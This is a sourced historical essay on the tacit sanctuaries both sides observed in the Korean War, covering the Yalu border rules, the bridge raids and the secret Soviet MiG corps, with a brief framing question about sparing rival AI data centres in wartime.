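# Mutual sanctuaries in the Korean War, and whether rival AI data centres could be spared in the same way

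## The war, its geography and the places each side left alone

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea, and the fighting stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. The Soviet Union armed the North, and China sent an army to help it in the autumn of 1950. An American-led United Nations force defended the South. Both sides depended on bases and supply routes that the enemy left alone, though no agreement required this. The United States did not bomb the airfields in Manchuria, in north-east China, that enemy fighters flew from. The Communist forces (the North Koreans, Chinese and Soviets) did not bomb the American bases in Japan, the port of Pusan or the ships that supplied the United Nations force.

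### The course of the war

Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945. When Japan surrendered, Soviet troops disarmed the Japanese north of the 38th parallel and American troops disarmed those south of it. The U.S. Army's official history describes the parallel as a line of temporary convenience, which became a border as two rival governments formed, one under the communist Kim Il Sung in the north and the other under Syngman Rhee in the south. Kim wanted to unite the country by force but needed Stalin's approval. Stueck (1998), in *The Korean War As History*, draws on Soviet and Chinese records to recount that Stalin approved the attack in April 1950 on condition that the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, also agreed. Stalin told Kim he would have to rely on Mao for rescue if the Americans caused trouble.

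The North had about 135,000 soldiers, with tanks and heavy artillery. The South had about 100,000 soldiers and no tanks or heavy artillery. The invaders reached its capital, Seoul, in four days. President Harry Truman sent American aircraft and ships and then ground troops, and the United Nations Security Council called on member states to help. General Douglas MacArthur led the combined force, the UN Command, and took orders from Washington through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. By August the defenders held only a perimeter around Pusan, in the far south-east.

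On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, the port of Seoul, well behind the North Korean lines. The invading army collapsed. Truman allowed MacArthur to pursue it across the parallel, and the aim of the war grew from repelling an invasion to unifying Korea. As the UN Command approached the Yalu River, the border with China, Chinese troops attacked in late October, broke off, and attacked again on 25 November. About 300,000 Chinese and what remained of the North Korean army faced a UN force of 200,000 and drove it back south of Seoul.

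The UN army recovered Seoul in March 1951. In April Truman dismissed MacArthur, who wanted to carry the war into China. By June the front lay close to the 38th parallel, roughly where the war had begun. Armistice talks opened in July and lasted two years, mainly because the two sides disagreed over whether prisoners had to go home against their will. The front moved little during the talks, but the killing continued. *Within Limits* (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), a short history published by the US Air Force, puts the UN Command's losses over the whole war at some 450,000 killed or wounded, about 300,000 of them South Korean. The UN Command estimated Chinese and North Korean military casualties at no less than three times its own.

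### The map

Korea is a peninsula whose only land frontier is in the north. The U.S. Department of State's *China–Korea Boundary* puts the border with China at about 880 miles (1,400 kilometres), nearly all of it along the Yalu and Tumen rivers and their tributaries. Korea also bordered the Soviet Union at its north-eastern corner. That border was only 18 kilometres long, according to Anzac Portal's *The theatre of war*, an Australian government page, but Soviet supplies came through it.

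The most important place in the air war was Antung, now called Dandong, on the Chinese bank of the Yalu. A road bridge and a railway bridge joined it to the Korean town of Sinuiju across the river. In October 1950 observers counted 100 fighters on Antung's airfield, and by June 1952 about 250 MiG-15s were based there. These jets were Soviet-built, and many had Soviet pilots, whose presence both Moscow and Washington kept quiet.

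The MiG had a short range, so most of the air fighting took place in the north-western corner of Korea, which American pilots called MiG Alley. MiG pilots would climb high over Manchuria, dive across the river at the American bombers and return to Chinese airspace. The American F-86 fighters flew from distant airfields and could stay for only about 20 minutes. In both world wars, as Thompson and Nalty point out, American fighter pilots had gone after the enemy over his own airfields, but in Korea they had to wait for him to cross the river.

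At the other end of the peninsula, the port of Pusan had enabled the UN Command to survive the summer of 1950, and it remained central to supply. Japan lay 160 kilometres away across the Korea Strait. A million tons of American military supplies crossed the Pacific each month, and much of it went to huge depots in Japan. Bombers flew to Korea from Japanese airfields, and when the UN army abandoned Seoul in January 1951, the F-86s withdrew to Japan too.

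### What each side spared and what it bombed

Americans at the time called Manchuria a "sanctuary", usually as a complaint. At the Senate hearings on MacArthur's dismissal, which the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* dates from 3 May to 27 June 1951, several senators thought that China was fighting without limits while the United States was not. The military chiefs disagreed, in testimony that stayed secret until the 1970s. Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* quotes General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, telling the senators that the Chinese had not used aircraft against front-line troops, supply lines or ports in Korea, or against bases in Japan. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, said that "the sanctuary business, as it is called, is operating on both sides".

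Bradley and Vandenberg spoke less than a year into the war and were defending a policy. Thompson and Nalty, writing four decades later about all three years of the war, give much the same list, with some exceptions that the generals had no reason to dwell on.

| Place | Its use in the war | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
| Antung and other Manchurian airfields | Bases for the MiG-15s | Washington never authorised an attack. American pilots hit Antung twice by mistake in 1950, and some later chased MiGs over the border |
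| Soviet territory | Source of aircraft and supplies | No authorised attack. Two lost American pilots strafed an air base in Siberia in October 1950 |
| Bridges over the Yalu | Route for Chinese troops | American aircraft bombed them from November 1950, with orders to hit only the Korean ends |
| Rashin, a Korean port within 20 miles of the Soviet border | Supply depot and railyard | The Joint Chiefs took it off the target list in 1950. American bombers struck it in August 1951 |
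| Sui-ho power station, on the Yalu | Electricity for North Korea and Manchuria | Spared until June 1952, then bombed |
| The rest of North Korea | Cities, industry, railways, dams | Heavy American bombing throughout the war |
| American bases and depots in Japan | Main rear base of the UN Command | No Communist attack |
| Pusan and other southern ports | Entry point for supplies | No Communist effort to disrupt the cargo |
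| Ocean-going ships | Supply for both sides | Neither side attacked them, though the Americans did attack North Korean fishing boats |
| UN front-line positions | Ground fighting | Chinese aircraft did not bomb or strafe them |

The South as a whole was not a sanctuary. North Korean aircraft strafed the airfields at Kimpo and Suwon in the first days of the war, before American fighters destroyed most of the planes, and armies fought over Seoul four times within a year. At sea, Communist mines off Wonsan delayed an American landing by two weeks in October 1950. The pattern of sparing ports and rear bases became clear later, when China had its own jet force but did not send it south.

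North Korea had no such protection. American aircraft dropped more than 500,000 tons of bombs, all aimed at targets in Korea. The Far East Air Forces, the main American air command in the region, dropped two-thirds of them, a greater weight than that of all the conventional bombs dropped on Japan in the Second World War. In mid-September 1950 its commander announced that his bombers had already destroyed practically every strategic industrial target in the country. Later campaigns targeted railways, power stations and the capital, Pyongyang, where local radio reported 7,000 casualties from one day's raids in July 1952. In May 1953 American aircraft broke three irrigation dams and flooded the rice fields below them.

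The line between permitted and forbidden targets ran between the two towns at the mouth of the Yalu. On 8 November 1950, 70 B-29s dropped more than 500 tons of incendiary bombs on Sinuiju, in North Korea, and destroyed about 60 percent of it. Antung, at the Chinese end of the bridges, stayed off the target list for the whole war. Truman's administration had forbidden fire-bombing of North Korean cities during the summer, partly to deny the enemy a propaganda issue, but by November it no longer objected. This limit on how heavily to bomb lasted only months, while the limit on where to bomb held until the armistice. The main limit on weapons that did hold was on the atomic bomb, which the United States had but did not use in the war.

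The UN side suffered militarily from the enemy's sanctuaries but benefited from its own. North Korea kept fighting after it lost its factories, because its weapons came from Chinese and Soviet factories that the Americans could not attack. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, told the senators that American transport in Korea ran at all hours, while the Chinese could move supplies only at night.

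### Sanctuary, limited war and tacit bargaining

*Sanctuary in the Korean War* (Bellamy 2012), a monograph by a US Air Force major, describes a sanctuary as a safe haven, often in a neighbouring country, where a force can rebuild without interference. A narrower definition is more useful for Korea: a place that one side uses to support the fighting and that the other side could attack but does not. A base that no enemy aircraft can reach is therefore not a sanctuary.

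A limited war is one in which the parties hold back some weapons, places or forces that they could use. The term describes the means they use and has little to do with the number of dead, so the Korean War counts as limited despite its many dead. Escalation is a widening of the war to new places, weapons or participants, or a rise in its intensity. The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) adds that more violence counts as escalation only if at least one of the parties sees it as crossing a significant threshold. This condition fits the Korean case well, since a single deliberate raid on Antung might have crossed such a threshold when another thousand tons of bombs on Pyongyang did not.

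Tacit bargaining means reaching an understanding through actions and expectations, without a stated agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling later made Korea a standard example of it. Whether it is a good example depends on why each side held back, which cannot be determined from the absence of bombing alone.

A side may leave a place alone because it cannot attack it. Bellamy gives older cases, such as the French army in Spain after 1808, which could not pursue guerrillas into the mountains. In Korea in the winter of 1950–51, the UN army was retreating, but the MiGs could not follow it far from Manchuria, and the airfields it had left behind in North Korea were not fit for them to use. The absence of MiG raids on southern ports in those weeks is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Soviet inaction is harder to explain this way, since Bradley told the Senate that the Soviet Union had about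 85 submarines near Korea, and none of them attacked the supply ships.

A government may also be able to attack but decline for reasons that do not depend on what the enemy does. Bellamy explains American restraint this way. American aircraft could reach Manchuria, but political leaders forbade attacks there because they feared that a wider war in Asia would lead to war with the Soviet Union in Europe. They had this reason for restraint whether or not Pusan was safe.

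Under reciprocity, by contrast, each side restrains itself only as long as the other keeps a matching restraint. Thompson and Nalty judge that Truman's administration almost certainly would have struck the Manchurian bases if Chinese aircraft had attacked the UN forces, and that it did not want to provoke such attacks. If they are right, American restraint was at least partly conditional, and Bellamy's account is incomplete. The administration probably had both motives.

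An intact airfield or port looks the same from outside whether the enemy lacked the bombers to attack it, spared it for its own reasons, or spared it on condition that the other side showed similar restraint. These explanations can be told apart only when something changes. If the enemy held back only because it lacked bombers, the restraint ends when bombers arrive. If it was following its own interests, a raid on its territory need not alter its policy, whereas a raid would immediately endanger a reciprocal restraint. Korea had few clear tests of this kind, so much of the argument rests on documents about what leaders intended. American records opened first, and the Soviet and Chinese ones followed much later, so the motives in Washington are better known than those in Moscow and Beijing. This makes it harder to show that there was a bargain, because a bargain requires both sides to make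 their restraint conditional and to have some idea that the other side is doing the same.

The historical question is how these limits arose and lasted for three years without an agreement, and which of the explanations fits each one. The second question is whether rival powers could spare each other's AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in the same way. In 2025 writers on AI policy proposed both threatening such sites and leaving them alone, and in 2026 strikes hit data centres in the Gulf. If a data centre survived a war untouched, it would be hard to tell, as with the airfield at Antung, whether the rivals had an understanding or the attacker only lacked the means or interest to strike it.

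## How the Yalu became the limit of American bombing in 1950

The United States ordered its aircraft to keep away from the Manchurian border in the first week of the war, more than three months before Chinese troops entered Korea. At first they also had to stay south of the 38th parallel. On 29 June 1950 Truman's advisers asked him to lift that restriction, because it kept pilots from striking the supplies and reinforcements moving from North Korea towards the front.

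### The first border orders

Schnabel and Watson (1998) describe how the National Security Council settled the new orders that afternoon in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the official history of the Joint Chiefs. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Frank Pace, the secretary of the army, accepted attacks north of the parallel but wanted them closely controlled, so that pilots hit only military targets and did not violate the borders. Truman agreed. He was more worried about a passage in the draft on possible Soviet intervention, and had it rewritten because he thought it implied that the United States was planning a war with the Soviet Union.

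The order reached MacArthur on the morning of 30 June, Tokyo time. It allowed him to attack air bases, depots, fuel stores and troop columns in North Korea when he judged it essential, but required "special care" that operations "stay well clear of the frontiers of Manchuria or the Soviet Union". If Soviet forces opposed him, his forces were to defend themselves, do nothing to aggravate the situation and report to Washington.

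The instruction that MacArthur's forces hold back even under Soviet attack, until Washington decided otherwise, does not fit a reciprocal restraint. China was not yet fighting, so it had no restraint to offer in exchange. In June, Washington could have had an understanding only with the Soviet Union. Acheson read the council a Soviet note that professed to oppose foreign interference in Korea and took it as a sign that Moscow would not send forces, but the order applied whether or not he was right.

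When the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a naval blockade of Korea on 1 July 1950, they told MacArthur to keep well clear of Manchurian and Soviet coastal waters. At the State Department's request, the secretary of the air force had every pilot briefed on the border rule. In August the Joint Chiefs allowed reconnaissance flights up to the Yalu in the north-west, but required them to stop short of the Soviet boundary in the north-east.

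"Well clear" specified no distance, and officials soon disagreed about what it meant. On 12 August American bombers struck the oil stores at Rashin, 17 miles from the Soviet border. The State Department protested that this was too close. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and General Bradley thought 17 miles was ample, and Truman sided with them. Less than a month later, Johnson and Bradley asked to bomb Rashin again. They said that most Soviet tanks for North Korea came through the port and that it held about a quarter of the country's oil.

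This time Acheson won the argument. In a memorandum to Truman he wrote of the Soviet leaders' "almost pathological sensitivity" about their borders, and warned that they might respond to a raid on Rashin by attacking American aircraft, reoccupying North Korea or lending it strategic bombers. His case rested on these possible responses, and he did not argue that a raid would end any existing Soviet restraint towards Pusan or Japan. The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to leave Rashin alone "at present".

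### Attacks across the border by mistake

Acheson's position was stronger in September because American pilots had crossed the frontier by then. On 28 August China complained that American aircraft had attacked targets in Manchuria, and the Soviet Union took up the complaint in the UN Security Council. The Joint Chiefs at once told MacArthur that his pilots must "exercise particular caution". Austin (1950), the American delegate to the United Nations, replied in a letter to the Council that the pilots' instructions "strictly prohibit them from crossing the Korean frontier". He wrote that he had no evidence of a breach and would welcome a UN commission to investigate on the spot.

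Within days Austin had to correct this. He told the Council on 31 August that one fighter might have mistakenly strafed an airstrip about five miles from the Korean border, according to *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield* (1950), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle. He proposed that a commission assess the damage, and said the United States would pay whatever the commission thought fair and discipline any pilot at fault. Jacob Malik, the Soviet delegate, said that such attacks "could develop into a general war". The UN Command's own inquiry later found that two fighters had crossed the Yalu and strafed the strip, near Antung.

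Washington responded differently to a clash at sea. On 4 September American naval fighters shot down a Soviet aircraft over the Yellow Sea, which the Americans said had fired on them. The American government refused to accept the Soviet protest notes, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Blames U.S. for Air Incident*, and Acheson referred the matter to the United Nations.

The worst mistake came on 8 October, when two American jets attacked a Soviet airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, which Moscow said was some 60 miles inside Siberia. The Joint Chiefs ordered MacArthur to enforce the border rule before they knew whether the Soviet charge was true. The charge was true, and on 19 October the United States apologised and offered to pay for the damage. In a note that the United Nations circulated, it blamed a navigation error and poor judgement by the pilots, who had not identified their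 target. The air force had removed the commander of their group and taken disciplinary action against both pilots.

Washington had another reason for this candour besides calming Moscow. In *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*, Barbour (1950) suspected that the Soviet Union was recording American violations for later propaganda. He urged Washington to investigate, publish what it found and keep its own record clear.

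Whatever the motive, the replies gave Moscow and Beijing useful information. They revealed publicly that there was an order not to cross the border, and the dismissal of a commander was some evidence that Washington meant to enforce it. Washington apologised for the attacks over land but rebuffed the complaint about the aircraft shot down at sea, which indicated that it would answer for violations of the frontier in particular. It asked for nothing in return, so an observer in Beijing could have learned from the replies where the Americans intended to stop, but not that Chinese behaviour had any bearing on it.

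He also had reasons to doubt them. In his first letter, Austin had reported no evidence of a raid that had in fact taken place. On 25 August the American secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, had suggested in a speech that the United States start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later the head of the Air War College boasted that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week.

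China's warnings were about ground troops. In early October Chou En-lai, its premier and foreign minister, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington's promise not to fly over the Yalu did not address that objection. The Joint Chiefs had also set a limit on the ground, telling MacArthur on 27 September to use only Korean troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders, but he dropped the restriction in October, in an order that Korean War Online calls extraordinary. The limit in the air therefore outlasted the limit on the ground, which was more likely to matter to China.

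After the Siberian attack, the State Department suggested a fixed northern boundary for American aircraft, possibly at latitude 39° 30′, not far north of Pyongyang. The Joint Chiefs rejected this on 1 November because UN troops were nearing the frontier and would need air support all the way to it. With that proposal rejected and flights over Manchuria still forbidden, the Yalu became the limit of American bombing.

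### The Yalu bridges

By then Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, and their reinforcements were coming across the river. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs had instructed MacArthur that if major Chinese units appeared anywhere in Korea, he was to fight on as long as he had a reasonable chance of success, but he could not attack anything inside China without permission from Washington. So the rule about the border remained in force, at least on paper, even after Chinese intervention, which was the event most likely to overturn it.

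On 5 November MacArthur ordered a two-week air offensive, with crews flying "to exhaustion" if necessary. They were to destroy the Korean ends of all the bridges over the Yalu and every factory, city and village between the river and the front, sparing only Rashin, the Sui-ho dam and the other hydroelectric plants. They were not to violate the border, and near it they could bomb only targets they could see.

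MacArthur did not ask Washington to approve bombing the bridges at Sinuiju, which his staff mentioned as a routine item in a teleconference. Lieutenant General George Stratemeyer, who commanded the Far East Air Forces, thought the plan important enough to describe to the air force's leaders in Washington, and they passed it on to Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense. Lovett was at the State Department by about ten on the morning of 6 November, three hours before the bombers were due to take off.

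Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records the objections that officials raised there. Lovett doubted that cutting the bridges was worth the danger of bombs landing in China. Dean Rusk, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, pointed out that the United States had promised to consult Britain before any action that might affect Manchuria. American diplomats were also seeking support that day for a Security Council resolution on the Chinese intervention. Douglas (1950) reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that Britain had agreed to co-sponsor the resolution. Rusk also worried that China could invoke its mutual assistance treaty with the Soviet Union.

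Acheson telephoned Truman, who had gone home to Missouri to vote. Truman said he would approve the raid only if the troops faced an immediate and serious threat. MacArthur had reported no such threat. Two days earlier he had advised the Joint Chiefs against "hasty conclusions" about what the Chinese were doing. At 11:47 a.m., little more than an hour before take-off, the Joint Chiefs told him to postpone all bombing within five miles of the Manchurian border and to explain why he wanted the bridges destroyed.

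MacArthur obeyed "under the gravest protest that I can make". He replied that men and equipment were pouring over the bridges, threatening "the ultimate destruction of the forces under my command", and that every hour's delay would mean more American and allied casualties. He considered the raid lawful and did not see it as an act of war against Chinese territory. He asked that Truman be told of the restriction personally, and Bradley read the cable to the president over the telephone. Truman still feared a border violation, but he deferred to the commander in the field.

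The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied to MacArthur on 6 November 1950. They agreed that destroying the Yalu bridges would help his army, unless it provoked a greater Chinese effort, and even a Soviet one, in response to "what they might well construe as an attack on Manchuria". He could bomb targets at Sinuiju and the "Korean end of Yalu bridges" if he still thought this essential to the safety of his forces. He could not bomb dams or power plants on the river, and he had to take extreme care to avoid violating Manchurian territory and airspace.

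MacArthur's order of the day before had already limited the bombing to the Korean ends of the bridges, so the Joint Chiefs' restriction was not a compromise with a general who wanted to bomb whole bridges. On 7 November he said that respecting the inviolability of Manchuria and Siberia had been a "cardinal obligation" of his headquarters since the war began. He and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about how close to the border Americans could safely bomb. MacArthur could hardly imagine that such a defensive raid would provoke a wider war, but the Joint Chiefs feared that China and the Soviet Union might not distinguish bombing the Korean half of a bridge from attacking China.

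The public learned of the restriction within days. The Press's newspaper account of the first raid, *U.S. Planes Bomb Yalu Bridges* (1950), said that ten of the bombers carried 80 half-ton bombs for the Korean end of the two bridges at Sinuiju.

Half a bridge was a very hard target for the bomber crews. The two bridges were 3,000 feet long, with foundations on bedrock. Major General Emmett O'Donnell, who led the bombers, later told the Senate that his crews could not fly over "an inch" of Manchuria. Because of the bend in the river above Antung, this left only one course to the bridges. Anti-aircraft gunners on the Chinese bank knew the course, set up their guns along it and forced the bombers above 20,000 feet. His crews reported that enemy fighters flew level with the bombers on the other side of the river, climbed just before the bombs fell, then attacked in a turn that took them back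 into Manchuria. When cloud covered the target, the bombers had to go elsewhere.

When the raids stopped on 5 December, they had cut four of the twelve bridges on Korea's northern border and damaged most of the others. But large numbers of Chinese troops had already crossed before the first raid. Chinese engineers had also laid pontoon bridges, and the Yalu was freezing, so troops could walk over it. Lovett had suspected on 6 November that the bombing would achieve little, since charts showed shallow water near the river's mouth. The rule against overflight made the raids more dangerous and less accurate, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because an army on foot could cross without intact bridges.

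### Hot pursuit

MiG-15 fighters appeared over Antung at the start of November, and on the 7th MacArthur complained to the Joint Chiefs that his orders gave enemy aircraft "a complete sanctuary" as soon as they crossed the river. He described the harm to morale and asked for instructions, but did not say whether he wanted to chase the aircraft or bomb their bases.

The Joint Chiefs proposed letting American pilots who came under attack pursue the attackers six or eight miles into Manchuria. This was much narrower than permission to bomb airfields. Marshall, Acheson and Truman all approved of the idea, but wanted to ask the other governments with troops in Korea before acting.

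On 13 November the State Department approached Britain, Canada, Australia, France and the Netherlands, and all five were opposed. They feared that the war would spread, and thought any such step should come only after the United Nations had announced a formal decision and tested the Chinese reaction. An official of one government said unilateral American action would support the Soviet charge that the United Nations was "only a front for the United States". The American ambassador in The Hague believed that the Dutch, and perhaps other NATO members, might dissociate themselves from the policy.

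The two official histories differ slightly on why the proposal ended. The army's history attributes it solely to the allies' answers. Schnabel and Watson add that enemy air attacks never grew serious enough to force the issue, and that the allies may have feared Soviet intervention. According to a report received by American intelligence, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing had told the Indian ambassador that the Soviet air force would join in if UN aircraft bombed Manchuria. Both explanations can be true, since the allies' refusal mattered more while the military need was moderate.

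In this case, at least, the president and his senior advisers were willing to let aircraft cross the Yalu, but they held back to protect a coalition whose members feared what China or the Soviet Union would do next. Nothing in the record of their decision suggests that they were protecting a bargain with China.

In the same weeks Washington came nearer to promising China that it would respect the frontier. On 10 November the United States, Britain, France and three other countries submitted a resolution to the Security Council calling for Chinese withdrawal from Korea. At French insistence, it also declared a policy of holding the Chinese frontier "inviolate". The State Department accepted the French text even though the Joint Chiefs had called the wording "wholly unacceptable" because it would guarantee a sanctuary to attacking Chinese aircraft. Marshall had wanted it made clear that no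 UN action affirmed such a sanctuary, even by implication.

China did not take up this possible exchange of an inviolable border for a Chinese withdrawal. In *China's Statement to U.N. On the Illegal MacArthur Report*, Chou (1950) declined on 11 November to join the Council's discussion. Truman then said publicly that the United States had never intended "to carry hostilities into China". The next day, a broadcast from Beijing scorned the assurance and alleged that the Americans meant to invade Manchuria. The Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. American aircraft still stayed on their side of the river, which suggests that the restraint did not depend on Chinese acceptance.

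### The priority of Europe

American leaders thought throughout 1950 that the main war might come elsewhere, against the Soviet Union. On 28 June Truman ordered a review of policy along the whole Soviet perimeter, and officials were watching Yugoslavia and Iran. Two days later, a government list of questions included where to expect "further Soviet moves" (Truman Library, *Check List #1*, 1950). The Joint Chiefs decided early that if major Soviet units entered the fighting, the United States should commit as little as possible to Korea and prepare for general war. One of their advisory committees recommended full mobilisation if the Soviet Union either attacked Western Europe or openly intervened in Korea.

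*Policy and Direction*, an army history (Schnabel, 1972), attributes Washington's unusually close control of the war partly to this danger and partly to a shortage of forces. The United States had few forces ready when the war began, and those it sent to Korea could not also defend Europe. MacArthur had told Truman in October that he might release a division for Europe by January.

The arrival of the Chinese increased this concern. Davies (1950), in *Memorandum by Mr. John P. Davies of the Policy Planning Staff*, told his State Department colleagues that the trouble on the Manchurian border could be understood only as part of the confrontation between the great powers. On 9 November the Joint Chiefs had advised Marshall more bluntly that Korea was a "strategically unimportant area" and that by concentrating its strength there the United States might "win the skirmish in Korea but lose the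 war against the USSR".

Not everyone in Washington shared the fear that bombing Manchuria would start a world war. The Central Intelligence Agency told the National Security Council on 9 November that air attacks north of the Yalu would probably not be enough by themselves to start one, though they would probably increase China's effort in Korea. MacArthur was more pessimistic. He told his political adviser on 14 November that if his coming offensive failed, he saw no alternative to bombing key points in Manchuria, and that the Soviet Union would then almost certainly enter the war. American leaders could not test either forecast without risking a world war, so the fear could determine policy even if the agency was right.

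For 1950, then, the evidence favours Bellamy's explanation, that the Americans held back for reasons of their own. But a tentative policy agreed in September allowed for air and naval action against China if it intervened, and the Joint Chiefs cited that policy on 9 November, when they warned that the enemy's use of the Manchurian border "may well become intolerable". Truman's advisers met on 21 November, three days before MacArthur's new offensive. Vandenberg and Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the navy, thought that if the offensive stalled, the United States might have to threaten to attack Manchuria unless the Chinese withdrew. The meeting ended without agreement on this, and on 25 November the Chinese attacked in force.

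## The hidden Soviet air war and why both governments kept it secret

Soviet pilots flew the MiG-15s that began crossing the Yalu in November 1950, and they fought American pilots over north-western Korea until the last months of the war. The Soviet government denied that its pilots were involved. By the spring of 1951 the American government had good evidence that they were, but it kept this secret too.

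### The Soviet fighter corps in Manchuria

The Soviet Union secretly sent MiG-15s to Antung in August 1950, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force records in *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*, but Stalin hesitated to let them fight. He had promised Mao that Soviet aircraft would handle the air war, but by 10 October he had changed his mind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He ordered Soviet advisers out of the North Korean divisions in case the enemy captured one. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, explains that military need overcame his reluctance. China had no air force that could protect the bridges its army was crossing. Twelve days after Chinese troops entered Korea, Stalin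 allowed Soviet fighters to cover them.

The 64th Fighter Aviation Corps took command of these units at the end of November. Its commander wrote in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) that they were to protect the main industrial and administrative centres of north-east China, and the rear of the Chinese and North Korean armies, from American air attack. The places he listed included the Yalu bridges, the Sui-ho power station and the airfields around Antung, so Moscow did not rely on American restraint alone to keep Antung safe.

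Until the middle of 1951 the corps put only about two regiments into combat, with up to 60 crews, because there were few airfields near the border and it also had to train Chinese and Korean pilots. A new airfield at Miaogou allowed it to use five regiments, or 120 to 150 crews, from July. In 1952 the corps had about 26,000 people, many of them manning anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and radar. Moscow rotated units to give them experience, so the total for the whole war was much higher, with at least twelve fighter divisions and some 70,000 air defence troops according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

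The corps claimed to have shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft while losing 319 of its own. The claim is far too high, since the US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air combat. But Soviet pilots changed how the Americans fought. On 12 April 1951 they attacked B-29s raiding the bridge at Sinuiju and shot down three. By winter the Americans no longer had enough escorts to send B-29s over the area by day, and switched to bombing at night.

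To hide who was flying, ground crews painted North Korean or Chinese markings on the MiGs, and the pilots wore Chinese or North Korean uniforms. The pilots had orders to speak Korean over the radio, but hardly any of them knew the language, so each carried a small tablet with common messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters. They could not look up phrases during a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the rule. In the later years of the war, many MiGs flew with Soviet insignia.

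The rules on where pilots could fly lasted longer. The corps first operated in an area bounded by the Yalu and the coast. When the Chinese and North Korean armies advanced south, it also had to cover targets up to 75 kilometres inside North Korea. Pilots could not fly over the Yellow Sea or over ground the UN Command held, because a captured pilot would have proved Soviet involvement. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh lost his aircraft while attacking B-29s and parachuted into UN-held territory, where he shot himself to avoid capture.

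These rules kept the Soviet part of the air war in one corner of Korea. The front settled more than 200 kilometres from Antung, so Soviet pilots who obeyed orders could not strafe UN troops. They also could not attack the carriers or supply ships. Stalin vetoed the use of Chinese bombers too, but without the veto, bombers sent against Pusan would still have flown most of the way without a Soviet escort.

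### What American intelligence knew

American intelligence learned of the Soviet pilots mainly by listening to their radio traffic. Soviet ground controllers watched the fighting on radar and told pilots where to go and when to attack. American linguists listened from South Korea and later from islands off the northern coasts. *The SIGINT Background* (Hatch and Benson, 2000), a history published by the National Security Agency, says that intercepts after March 1951 showed Soviet control of fighters in the far north of Korea. In late April, listeners overheard Soviet aircraft boxing in an American squadron and warned it in time to escape.

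One of the linguists, posted to Seoul, later described the work in American Heritage's *Attack The Sabres*. The controllers changed their call signs every month, but he and his colleagues knew their voices from hearing them daily. He once heard a flight leader, still circling over Manchuria, answer with an obscenity after a controller had twice ordered him to cross the Yalu and attack the F-86 Sabres.

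In July 1952 the CIA (1952) reported the air force listening service's estimate, based on intercepts from March to May, that Soviet pilots flew at least three quarters of the MiGs that engaged in combat. Chinese pilots flew about a tenth, and most of the Chinese flights were a show of force that avoided UN aircraft.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of the same month, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, American analysts thought that Soviet pilots were doing so much of the fighting that the UN and the Soviet Union were waging a "de facto air war" over North Korea. They believed Moscow could add more aircraft, "under methods presently employed", without serious risk of a wider war. But they doubted that Soviet leaders believed they could send Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory without "a grave risk of global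 war". The analysts thus saw more danger in where Soviet pilots flew than in how many there were, and had identified much the same limit that Moscow had set for its own pilots.

The US government told the American public none of this. Weathersby judges that Truman "very intentionally kept that a secret" to avoid a public outcry for war against the Soviet Union. It stayed secret for decades after he left office. The linguist complained that even the air force's own history of the war mentioned only unconfirmed reports of Russian pilots flying from time to time.

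### The clash near the Oriskany

The biggest exception to the flight rules came on the other side of Korea and involved fighters from the Soviet Union's own air defences. On 18 November 1952 three American carriers were in the Sea of Japan, about 80 nautical miles south of Vladivostok and closer to it than ever before. Their aircraft were attacking targets around Hoeryong, in Korea's far north-east. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A U.S. Navy vs. Soviets Overwater Dogfight, 18 November 1952*, Soviet controllers sent seven MiG-15s from an airfield near Vladivostok with orders to attack the Americans.

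The carrier Oriskany launched four F9F Panthers, which were about 100 knots slower than the MiGs. One had fuel pump trouble and turned back with its wingman to circle the carrier. The other two, flown by Lieutenant Royce Williams and Lieutenant David Rowlands, kept climbing until four MiGs attacked them from the right. Williams hit the last of the four, and Rowlands followed it down, which left Williams alone against six. He kept turning so none could line up behind him, and fired at any that crossed his sights until he had used all 760 rounds. A cannon shell then tore a hole in his wing. He escaped into cloud and landed on the Oriskany at 170 knots, far above the normal speed.

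At the time, the Navy credited Williams with shooting down one MiG and damaging another. After the Cold War, Russian sources revealed that at least four Soviet pilots had died. Williams received the Medal of Honor in February 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Secretary of War inducts Naval Aviator and Medal of Honor recipient* (2026) now credits him with shooting down three MiGs and severely damaging a fourth.

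The fight was never a secret. In 1953 the men's magazine Stag published a reasonably accurate account by the commander of Williams's squadron. But that account, like the navy's confidential reports, referred to the attackers only as "enemy" aircraft or "MiGs", so Stag's readers could have supposed that the pilots were Chinese or North Korean. A radio intelligence team hidden aboard the cruiser Helena had heard the Soviet controllers and confirmed that the aircraft were Soviet. That intelligence remained top secret for decades.

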